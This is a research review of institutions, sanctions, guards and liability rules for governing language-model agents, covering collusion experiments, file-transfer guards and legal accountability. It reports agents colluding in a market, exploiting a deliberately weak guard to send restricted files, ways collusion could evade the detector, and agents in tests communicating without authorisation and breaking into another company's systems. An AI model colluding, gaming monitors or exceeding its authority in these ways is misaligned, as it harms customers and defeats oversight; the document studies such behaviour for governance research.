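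However, all 2,581 claims were true, so the experiment did not test whether the institution would catch a false one, as Marsden and colleagues acknowledge. Another part of the system was tested. When the researchers told the original inhabitants about a load of ore that did not exist, the inhabitants made 5,455 attempts to act on this information, and the institution refused them all.

These results come from one designed world. The experiments on the inhabitants' minds used only three runs per condition, and the replacement test used one language model. No agent had a reason to look for a way around the institution, and the saboteurs worked at night only because the scenario required it.

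The settlement's institution also had a record of everything that physically happened, so it could easily check whether an agent had hauled the ore. A police institution would have no comparable record of what happens to a file on another force's computer.

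## Do agents comply better when instructed, blocked or fined?

A fine deters a profit-seeking agent only if the agent expects to lose at least as much from the fine as it gains from the violation. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write this condition as

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from breaking the rule, and p is the probability that the institution finds enough evidence to act. S is the agent's expected loss once the institution acts, including fines and any income lost during suspension, with later losses counting for less.

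If a violation gains an agent 200 and the chance of detection is 40 per cent, the penalty must be at least 500 to offset the gain, because 0.4 × 500 = 200. If the chance is 10 per cent, the penalty must be at least 2,000. In theory, an institution can therefore make up for a poor monitor with larger penalties, but it may be able to collect only what the agent has deposited, and demanding a larger deposit keeps some honest agents away.

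Some fines work as fees and aren't meant to deter. Bench-Capon notes in *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* that a library may be happy for a reader to keep a book and pay the fine. When no payment could make up for the harm, as in a train crash, the sanction has to make violation clearly worse than compliance for everyone who might break the rule. A fine for leaking an informant's name, for example, is useless if a police force is willing to pay it.

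The condition, which compares the penalty with one round's gain, is still correct when a violation runs for several rounds before anyone stops it, as long as the chance of detection is the same in every round. If that chance is 40 per cent, the violation lasts 2.5 rounds and earns 500 on average, so a penalty of 500 cancels the gain.

But a detector may need several rounds of evidence before it can act. If the first four rounds are safe, they add 800 to the expected gain, and the penalty has to rise to 1,300. An agent that knew this could stop after the fourth round and keep the 800, so no penalty would deter it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simulated marketplace. One rule penalised a merchant only when complaints crossed a threshold, so a cheating merchant could make sales without penalty between crossings. The merchant did about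 twice as much damage under this rule as under one that charged for every excess complaint.

### Fines that adapt

An institution that treats agents as black boxes doesn't know what they gain from a violation, so it can't calculate the right fine in advance. It could instead start the fine at zero and adjust it. Lopes Cardoso's thesis, *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting* (2010), tested this in simulations with 10,000 agents and 1,000 rounds.

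Each duty in a contract had its own fine. After every round, the institution counted how many agents had broken the duty. If the share was above a tolerated level, about 10 per cent when most agents faced the duty, the institution raised the fine by 0.1. Otherwise it lowered the fine by 0.01, because high fines discourage agents from signing contracts.

The agents differed in their risk tolerance, r, and their social awareness, s, both between 0 and 1. An agent signed a contract only if

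highest fine ≤ 10r ÷ (1 − r),

and it performed a duty only if

saving from breaking the duty ≤ 10s ÷ (1 − s).

Performing a duty cost 10, so in the simplest version an agent that broke it saved 10 minus the fine. If r and s are both 0.5, the agent signs at any fine up to 10 and would perform even without a fine. If both are 0.1, it signs only if the fine is at most 1.1 but performs only if the fine is at least 8.9, so no fine can make it do both. When Lopes Cardoso gave most of the population values near 0.1, few agents signed contracts, and those that did broke them.

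With more varied populations, the fines settled at stable levels, which were lower where agents were more socially aware. Some agents could anticipate the duties that would follow a violation, such as returning a payment. Once the fines for ignoring these later duties were high enough, agents stopped violating the original duties, and the fines on the original duties fell to zero. This suggests that an institution should make the later duties costly to ignore before it raises the fine for the first violation.

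In the simulations, the institution detected every violation. An institution that detected only 5 per cent of violations would record a violation rate of 5 per cent even when every agent broke the duty. It would then lower the fine, although the deterrence condition requires a higher one. Before using this method, a real institution would need to estimate how many violations it misses, perhaps through random audits.

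These fines depend on how a whole population behaves, but an institution can also raise the penalty for an individual agent that keeps offending. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds such graduated sanctions to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners serves a year less by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Once the sanctions add more than a year to the sentence for betrayal, each prisoner serves less time by not betraying the other.

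### The Cournot market experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested graduated sanctions on language models in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products. In an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, such agents had divided the market without communicating, each taking over one product.

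The figures from that earlier experiment show why firms earn more by dividing the market. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. Suppose each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and each has a different cheaper product. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both prices are then about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. The gain from collusion, Δπ, is about 356.

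The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, ungoverned agents were told only to maximise long-run profit. In the second, every prompt also contained a written prohibition on colluding, dividing the market or restricting output. In the third, an institution could punish the agents.

The institution was built around a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. It resembles an ISLANDER protocol, except that the states describe a firm's legal standing instead of a stage in a conversation. Two programs applied it:

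- The detector, called the Oracle, looked for four signals in the market data: firms changing output together, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. It used fixed thresholds and no language model.
- The Controller checked that the graph allowed a proposed sanction, applied it and recorded it in a log that nobody could alter.

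The sanctions escalated from a warning, which cost the firm nothing, to fines and then suspension. The fines rose from 35 to 75 to 100 per cent of a round's profits, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. A fined firm could earn a credit through two rounds of better behaviour and use it to reduce its fine by one level.

In the example above, the lowest fine, 630, would by itself deter a firm from colluding if the chance of paying it was at least 56 per cent. The highest fine, 1,800, would do so if the chance was at least about 20 per cent.

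Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue for this design in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title. Training cannot guarantee an agent's goals, they argue, and agents that behave well alone may still collude when they interact. Developers should therefore also shape the environment so that complying becomes an agent's best choice.

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with each of the others. These six configurations gave 90 runs per condition. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe):

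| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The institution reduced the mean score in all six configurations. If it had made no difference, all six scores would have moved in the same direction only about 3 per cent of the time. The written prohibition had mixed effects. When Grok-4 Fast played itself, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but for two GPT-5 Mini agents it rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

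The threat of sanctions alone was not enough to deter collusion. The institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In those 81 runs, the first sanction took effect around round five on average. Since the first sanction is only a warning, firms could collude for several rounds before they lost any money.

### What the market scores leave out

The detector and the outcome score both measure how concentrated each product is in one firm's hands and how specialised each firm is. An agent that learned to avoid sanctions by keeping these measures low would get a good outcome score even if it had found another way to collude.

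In the example above, the two firms could each make 30 units of both products. The prices would be 70, the same as when they divide the market, and each firm would earn 1,500 instead of the competitive 1,444. The detector might pick up the similarity in their outputs, but the score would be 0 because neither firm specialises in or dominates a product. The price customers paid would have been a better test. The researchers reported that total profits were about 16 per cent lower with the institution than without governance, but part of that fall came from the fines.

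It is also unclear whether the fines caused the improvement, because every agent that faced fines also received a notice each round. The notices gave both firms' standing, warned of penalties and advised the agents to diversify across products. The written prohibition contained no such feedback. The experiment therefore can't show whether the notices would have worked without fines, or whether the fines would have worked with much less advice.

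### The POLIS experiments

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) studied instructions and blocking in a setting much closer to the police case. It is the first paper from POLIS, a research programme on institutions for AI agents.

An agent working for an organisation, Alpha, holds a restricted file and needs a specialist to complete a task. It can use Alpha's own specialist or send the file to one at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only with approval, or after an authorised process has removed the sensitive content. Sending it to Beta is worth 10 points whether or not it is permitted, minus 1 point if the agent asks for approval first. The value of doing the work inside Alpha ranges from 10 points down to 2, and the lower it is, the stronger the agent's incentive to break the rule.

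Abdullah X tested six treatments on four models, with 384 episodes per treatment:

| Treatment | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed lawfully |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed written rule, plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that trusts changeable labels | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks original permissions | 0 | 367 |

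There were no violations under either the detailed written rule or the sounder guard, which checked original permissions. Agents given the detailed rule never tried to send the file unlawfully. With the guard, agents tried to do so in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt. The agent then finished the task lawfully in 44 of those episodes and did not finish it in the other seven.

These recoveries weaken the objection that blocking leaves an agent stuck. A blocked agent could still choose another action, and a lawful route was always available. The police protocol discussed earlier offered no lawful way to warn region B about a murder.

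All 22 violations under the other guard had the same cause. The guard worked as its designer intended but checked the wrong record, a label that could change during ordinary work on the file and so permit a transfer nobody had authorised. Abdullah X deliberately built this weakness into the test to see whether agents would use it. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the violations, and two of the four models committed none. The agents knew which record the guard checked, and they might have used the weakness less often otherwise.

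A police institution should record who restricted a file and lift the restriction only when somebody with the authority to do so acts. Otherwise, editing or copying the file might appear to make it lawful to share.

The written rule's perfect result is less reliable than the guard's. When Abdullah X reworded the task in equivalent ways, agents with the detailed rule broke it in 1.7 per cent of episodes, while the sounder guard still allowed no violations. Agents that also saw the file's original permission did worse than those with the detailed rule alone, and Abdullah X does not explain why. Even with no violations in 384 episodes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 per cent. The designer has a further reason to trust a guard, which cannot let an unlawful transfer through as long as its records are correct and every transfer passes through it.

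A smaller experiment suggests that information alone can change behaviour. Four agents shared a computing resource, and the system capped each request at 30 units. The cap was visible to only some agents. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximise the group's welfare, requests for exactly 30 rose from 2 in 256 to 16 in 256 when the cap was visible. When agents were also told to request only what they needed, there were no requests for exactly 30. The notices in the Cournot market could also have influenced agents independently of any fines.

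### Why did written rules fail in one study and work in the other?

The rules may have differed in clarity. The detailed POLIS rule described the forbidden transfer, ruled out likely excuses and stated what the agent should do instead. The short rule gave much less guidance, and 27 violations remained under it, so the level of detail probably affected compliance.

The Cournot prohibition was harder to apply. It forbade firms to specialise in ways that created monopolies, but also instructed each agent to maximise its firm's profit. In the example above, even competing firms make more of the product that costs them less. The prohibition did not specify how much specialisation was too much.

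How much agents lose by obeying may also have mattered. A POLIS agent could always ask for approval and earn 9 points instead of 10, so complying reduced its reward by at most a tenth. In the market example, giving up collusion costs each firm about a fifth of its profits every round.

Repeated contact is another possible explanation. The market agents faced the same rival throughout and kept notes on its behaviour, whereas a POLIS episode lasted at most six actions. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied language model agents that check each other's work and have started to waive a rule together. Their memory sustained the collusion after the researchers removed the incentive. A prohibition might therefore work better before collusion starts than afterwards, although the market agents were under one from the beginning.

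The two studies also used different models, but this is unlikely to explain all of the difference in their results. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a market in which agents set prices, and found in additional tests that GPT-5 Mini agents were sensitive to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. A written rule can therefore influence this model even when profits are at stake, although the same model colluded more in the Cournot market after receiving the prohibition. An agent told not to collude on price can lower its price, which may be easier than judging how much specialisation is lawful.

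Clarity seems to me the best-supported explanation, because it is the only one with a direct comparison inside either study. To test it against the cost of obeying, researchers could give agents in the same market either the original prohibition or a specific rule, such as a limit on each firm's share of a product. They would also vary how much profit the agents lose by complying. The explanations predict different results for the specific rule without fines:

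| Explanation | Obeying costs little | Obeying costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity matters most | Agents comply | Agents comply |
| Cost matters most | Agents comply | Agents collude |

The same experiment could test notices and fines separately to find out which improved the Cournot results. It should measure collusion by the prices customers pay, provided the detector does not use those prices. Clearing the agents' notes in some runs would test the effect of memory.

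An easier test would be to repeat the POLIS experiment with approval worth 2 points instead of 9, so that every lawful route became unattractive at the highest pressure level. If agents with the detailed rule still never tried to break it, what agents lose by obeying would be a much less convincing explanation.

Abdullah X proposes a different experiment that would separately vary what the agent is told about the rule, which record the guard relies on, and whether the agent is told how the guard works. This would help explain the differences among the POLIS treatments, but not the disagreement with the Cournot study, because the POLIS transfer experiment has no fines and no rival that the agent meets repeatedly.

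### Blocking and fining in the same town

Nobody seems to have replicated either study. The closest later work, *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), compared blocking with sanctions in a simulated town. Ten agents, all using the same Grok model, could work, talk and vote, but also punch or intimidate one another, steal, and set fire to buildings. Committing a crime raised an agent's Influence, a score that determined its pay, while a proven report of the crime lowered that score.

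Over five runs per condition, the results were:

| Condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Sanctions, with proof from witnesses | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions, with proof from a signed record of every action | 260 | 9 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 |

Anchor, an agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", committed about 90 per cent of the crimes. In its reasoning, it treated being reported as more conflict instead of as a loss. The deterrence condition assumes that a sanction takes away something the agent values, and for Anchor it apparently did not. The other agents committed fewer crimes when there were sanctions, though five runs are too few to be sure that the sanctions were the cause.

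Victims rarely reported crimes in this experiment because they had to walk to the police station. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore ran another in which agents could report from anywhere, and the agents reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 92 per cent of reports, while witnesses proved 42 per cent. Agents committed fewer crimes with the record in four of five pairs of runs. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

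Even an agent that cared about Influence had a reason to offend. An act of intimidation gained it 80 points, and a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported and proof certain, the expected loss was about 69 points, which was less than the gain. The penalty would have had to be about 242 points to deter intimidation, or about 500 if proof had to come from witnesses. The experiment therefore shows that these sanctions failed to stop Anchor, but it does not show that larger ones would fail with ordinary agents.

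There is other evidence that language models respond to punishment differently from people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) examined a game in which each of four players has 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. When players could punish one another, people contributed about 12 more tokens in the final round, while the language model agents contributed slightly fewer. The agents did not face a known fine for a specific act, so the result is more relevant to punishment among equals than to an institution with published penalties.

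Sanctions also endangered the agents who reported crimes. In the experiment where agents could report from anywhere, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them. Blocking does not depend on reports, but it works only for the acts it covers. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up the allowance for intimidation and switched to punching.

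Whoever runs the guard also has to be honest. In a further experiment, the agents belonged to three organisations. When one organisation ran the guard for everyone and cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation instead checked each action against its own copy of the record, the same tricks led to no crimes and no false convictions.

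The researchers programmed the cheating themselves and expected these outcomes from the design. Two of them had also designed the record system that performed best. Still, any institution that serves rival organisations faces this danger. If one of the 25 regional police forces ran the guard for all of them, the others would need a way to check that the guard also blocked that force's own unlawful requests.

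## Who answers when an agent breaks a legal norm?

Sanctions failed to stop Anchor in the simulated town because they only lowered a game score that it did not seem to value. Outside a simulation, an agent usually has an owner with more to lose. In *Regulated MAS*, a chapter on multi-agent systems governed by norms, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues ask whether the regulations of a virtual marketplace apply to the software agents that trade there or to the people behind them.

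On one view, the regulations apply to the people whom agents represent. In commerce, an agent represents a principal, who bears the consequences if the agent breaks a rule. Similarly, when an accountant prepares a government filing for a business, the owner answers for it unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. On this view, agents in a purely virtual world might still act on their own behalf and be subject to that world's rules themselves.

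The exception for accountants does not apply to software agents, because they cannot lose a licence or pay damages as an accountant can. Somebody else therefore has to take the agent's share of the blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about the duties of loyalty and care that a human agent owes the principal. The law can enforce these duties against a human agent, but an AI agent cannot owe them, so the law has to place them on someone else, such as the deployer (the person or organisation that puts the agent to use).

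Some lawyers would nevertheless impose duties on agents directly, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that agents already comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status. But if a duty falls only on an agent, a victim has no one to collect compensation from.

More than one party may be responsible for an agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review, describes legal scholar Anat Lior's test, which identifies the principal by involvement, supervisory power and ability to control the agent directly. Suppose a police force's software agent gives an informant's name to another region. The force that ran the agent could configure it and switch it off, so it is the most obvious principal. The developer may be another if the force could not change the policy that caused the leak. The officer who typed the query had no control over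 the agent that answered, and the institution's operator controlled only whether the message was delivered.

Lior accepts that several principals can be liable together, and she favours strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. That would help the informant, who could hardly find out which of these parties made the mistake.

### An agent that returns under a new name

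An institution can hold a principal responsible only if it knows who the principal is. Noriega and colleagues point out that an institution can easily give every participant an account, but that identifying participants in the physical world is harder.

Without that connection, expulsion is a weak sanction. Take the earlier example of a violation that gains an agent 200 and has a 40 per cent chance of detection. If expulsion costs the agent 2,000 in future business, the expected loss is 800, so the violation does not pay. But if the owner can register the same program under a new name for 50, and the new name attracts as much business as the old one, the expected loss falls to 20. The real cost of expulsion is

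min(value of the old identity, cost of replacing it).

In this example, a replacement would have to cost at least 500 to deter the violation.

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that copying and replacing agents weakens reputation as an incentive and makes sanctions harder to enforce. An owner who runs ten copies of an agent loses little when the institution expels one. An owner can also keep an agent's name but change the model behind it, so a good record no longer predicts the agent's behaviour. Törnberg therefore argues for holding identifiable people or organisations accountable and keeping records of what each agent did and which model it used.

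Even a known owner may have nothing to lose. A fraudster could register an agent through a new company with no assets. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes three ways to make money available for victims:

- The agent's creator or operator bears full liability. This fits existing law, but gives that person a reason to control the agent tightly and so limits what it can do.
- Every agent carries insurance. The insurer pays the victim, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible.
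- The agent posts cryptocurrency as collateral, and has to post more if its reputation is poor.

Collateral can compensate a victim even if nobody can find the owner, but only up to the amount the agent posted. Insurance protects victims better when the owner is insolvent, and it gives the insurer a reason to examine the agent before covering it.

In the police case, by contrast, each force is easy to identify and can't return under another name, but a fine only takes money from a public budget. The officers who chose the agent's policy may not notice it. A suspension that stopped their own requests would be harder to ignore.

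### House rules, contracts and public law

An agent in an institution may be subject to rules from three sources. In *Electronic institutions for B2B*, Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira (2007) describe a design for trade between businesses in which agents negotiate contracts and the institution then monitors and enforces them. An agent accepts the institution's own rules when it takes on a role, which they call signing a "social contract". For example, a seller might have to answer every request for a quotation within two units of time.

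Agents can add their own norms to this framework. Several companies might form a consortium, agree on the quantity and price of the goods each will supply, and then make individual deals under that agreement. Public law applies to all of them whether or not they agreed to it.

| | Who makes the rules | Who is bound | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution's own rules | The operator | Participants who take on a role | The operator |
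| Contracts | The parties | The parties | The parties, by agreement |
| Public law | Legislatures and courts | Everyone within its reach | Legislatures and courts |

If a seller's agent passes a buyer's personal data to an advertiser, that single act might break the marketplace's confidentiality rule, a clause in the contract with the buyer, and data protection law. The marketplace's operator can overlook the breach of its own rule and the buyer can forgive the breach of contract, but neither can excuse the breach of data protection law.

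### Which norm prevails?

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira borrow the idea of default rules from contract law, where they fill the gaps in a contract so the parties only have to write down what they want to do differently. Their paper *Norm Defeasibility in an Institutional Normative Framework* places each contract in a context inside a larger one, and the outermost context is the whole institution. Two norms conflict if the same recorded facts trigger both and one comes from a context inside the other's. The norm from the inner context then prevails.

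In their example, the institution's default rule gives a supplier two units of time to deliver an order and the buyer two units to pay. A contract among several companies gives one supplier, Jim, five units to deliver any order of more than 99 items. Tom places an order with Jim at time 1:

| Tom's order | Norm that applies | Jim must deliver by | Tom must pay by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 items | Institution's default | 3 | 3 |
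| 100 items | Contract | 6 | 3 |

Another member, Sam, has negotiated the right to pay only after delivery, which takes two norms. The first obliges the supplier to deliver and overrides the whole default rule, including the buyer's duty to pay. The second obliges Sam to pay once the goods have arrived. Without the second norm, Sam would have no duty to pay.

When norms conflict, lawyers may prefer the later norm, the more specific one, or the one from the higher authority. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira say their approach is closest to preferring the more specific norm, but they also call it a kind of "lex inferior" because the lower-level norm wins. In public law, the higher authority's norm has to win.

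The difference matters because Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's model allows a norm that prescribes nothing. If the duty to delete police data were an ordinary norm in such an institution, two forces could sign a contract containing a norm with the same trigger and no prescription. The contract's norm would prevail, so the institution would never create the duty to delete. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira leave to future work the norms that contracts cannot override. An institution that enforces statutes needs such norms from the start, and should refuse to register a contract that would displace one.

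### A fine for a debt already paid

In the 2007 design, the institution recognises a payment if a certified bank reports it or if both the payer and the recipient confirm it. If a buyer pays in cash and the seller denies receiving the money, neither condition is met, and the institution records a violation when the deadline passes. It can then lower the buyer's reputation, impose a further obligation or cut off access to services such as negotiation. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira accept that an agent risks punishment if it fails to convince the institution that it complied.

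A court would treat the buyer differently. She would receive notice of the claim and a hearing where she could produce her receipt. A judge would have the authority to decide whether cash handed to the seller's driver counted as payment. If the buyer lost, she could usually appeal to different judges. If an official had punished her wrongly, she might also be able to claim compensation for lost business.

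The institution's rules for monitoring obligations include none of this. They fix in advance what counts as payment, which someone else might reasonably contest. In the later version of the model, the institution only adds to its records, so a violation stays there unless the designer creates a way to cancel it. The Utrecht norm frame has fields for sanctions and repairs, but none for compensating someone the institution punished by mistake. Such mistakes will happen, because an institution with poor evidence can blame the wrong agent.

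Noriega and colleagues recognise that the agent that broke a norm may not be the guilty party. They set out what due process would require:

- a standard for proving that a violation occurred;
- the means to assemble and check that proof;
- procedures for bringing charges, presenting a defence, weighing the evidence and norms, and reaching a decision.

They regard most of this as open research. Their list covers a hearing well but omits appeals and liability for wrongful decisions.

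### Human review and public logs

Designers have suggested several ways to fill these gaps. In his part of the chapter, Noriega proposes that an institution sometimes give an offender the benefit of the doubt and let it argue its case. He adds that such arguments could help improve the rules. For example, the buyer's receipt might persuade the institution to recognise cash payments.

The chapter also describes a prototype, the Green Open Innovation platform, on which companies and individuals can agree to work together on sustainable business projects. If they disagree over a contract, they can use an automated procedure or ask for an expert human mediator. A mediator can help the parties settle but normally cannot impose a decision, so a seller who is lying about the cash has little reason to concede.

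An institution cannot resolve every case itself. An agent may break a norm, then break the norm meant to compensate for that breach, and so on until the institution has no further response. Noriega and colleagues propose passing such cases to the surrounding organisation, and suggest that an institution can rely on the ordinary legal system for severe violations.

Törnberg wants institutions to record their decisions and reasons, and to allow independent appeals that can overturn those decisions. He designed and runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for autonomous research agents, which holds the agents' operators accountable under persistent identities. The journal publishes its rules in a document that programs can read, numbers each version, and keeps a public log of activities and decisions. He presents it as an illustration and reports no results from it, so it does not yet show whether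 such appeals correct mistakes. He also warns that appeals may repeat the original bias unless they are independent. For example, two agents built on the same model might misread a receipt in the same way.

A public log lets outsiders find mistakes, but somebody still needs the power to correct them. A public log also suits a journal much better than a police institution, where publishing every request would reveal investigations. An independent inspector could instead examine the police log and hear complaints from people who are not allowed to see it.

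Having a person review every small fine would be slow and expensive. An institution could instead notify the owner, hold the money for a week and collect it only if nobody objected. A person would hear the objections, and no expulsion would become permanent without a hearing. The operator would also have to pay for its own errors, which would give it a reason to avoid them.

Such protections are rare where agents already meet in large numbers. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) draws on the sociologist Talcott Parsons to derive sixteen institutions that a society of agents needs, including one that judges disputes and interprets rules. Ruan examined public evidence about OpenClaw, an ecosystem of independently run agents that find one another over the internet. OpenClaw had at most 19 per cent of the functions on Ruan's checklist and almost no active governance. A different checklist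 would give a different figure, but OpenClaw's agents have little access to anything like a court.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act does not define "agent", but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three parties with different duties: the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the agent built on it, and the deployer. One company may fill more than one of these roles.

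The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as an agent that ranks job applicants, and will start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Most of the Act's rules, including transparency requirements for agents that interact with people, began to apply on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission and national authorities also gained enforcement powers (European Commission, 2026).

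The Act mainly sets duties for companies, so victims usually have to seek compensation under other law. Smith, in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a shorter guide with the same main title, points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which introduces strict liability for defective AI systems from late 2026. Smith considers failure to meet the AI Act's accuracy requirement strong evidence of a defect.

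California has taken a narrower approach. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It does not make anyone automatically liable, because defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. If the informant's case came before a Californian court, the police force and the developer could still blame each other, but not the agent.

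Courts elsewhere have also refused to let companies disclaim responsibility for their software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a 2024 Canadian decision, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Indian law seems likely to reach a similar result for contracts. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a company must honour the orders its agent places if the agent serves as the company's tool and stays within its authority.

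Liability is harder to assign when an agent does something its owner never wanted than when it does the job it was given, as in the Canadian and German cases. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. Törnberg recounts that about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to learn how OpenAI was evaluating them. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear legal answer.

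Liability in the United States was still unsettled that autumn. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubted that existing law covered rogue agents. Congress was drafting bills. On 2 December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still identified essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models.

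*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that deployers know or ought to know that agents can exceed their instructions and cause irreversible harm, because agents have done so in published incidents. If courts agree, this could narrow these gaps, since each new incident will make it harder for a defendant in California to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Would a court accept the institution's ruling?

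The Commission's explanation of how the AI Act applies to agents does not mention rulings by electronic institutions, and California's rule concerns only the defences available in court. Neither gives these rulings legal force, though another law might.

A court could still enforce the contract behind the ruling. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira (2006), in *Institutional Reality and Norms*, want agents' agreements to be legally binding contracts. The court would decide for itself whether somebody had broken the contract, and could use the institution's log as evidence. The log would be incomplete, because their institution records only the messages that agents send to it, and agents are free to communicate elsewhere.

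Arbitration might make the institution's decisions easier to enforce. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards, but they can refuse if the losing party did not receive proper notice or could not present its case. An institution that issues fines automatically would have difficulty providing either notice or a hearing. Courts would be much more likely to enforce a decision by a human arbitrator whom the owners had agreed to in advance and who had heard both sides.

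An institution that holds a deposit can collect a fine without going to court. The owner then has to sue to get the money back, even if the agent did nothing wrong. A fair appeal inside the institution therefore matters most for small fines, which are not worth a lawsuit.

### Accountability to the people affected

An institution can follow fair procedures and still serve the wrong purpose. One of Törnberg's seven principles is that people should decide an institution's objectives and which risks are acceptable, while agents choose how to pursue those objectives. He adds that the people who make these decisions must be accountable to those affected. He proposes experiments that would compare similar groups of agents under different rules, but accepts that these experiments could only show whether agents pursue an objective, not whether it is legitimate.

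MoltJournal implements five of the seven principles, covering matters such as peer review, editorial authority and error correction. It does not implement human control over objectives, so it provides little guidance on how to achieve it.

Enforcing a contract between companies is legitimate largely because each company chose to join the institution and accepted the terms. The informants, suspects and other citizens named in police files made no such choice. Parliament acts for them when it sets the rules, but a citizen whose file a police force has kept too long also needs a way to complain to an independent body, even though no agent in the institution represents her.
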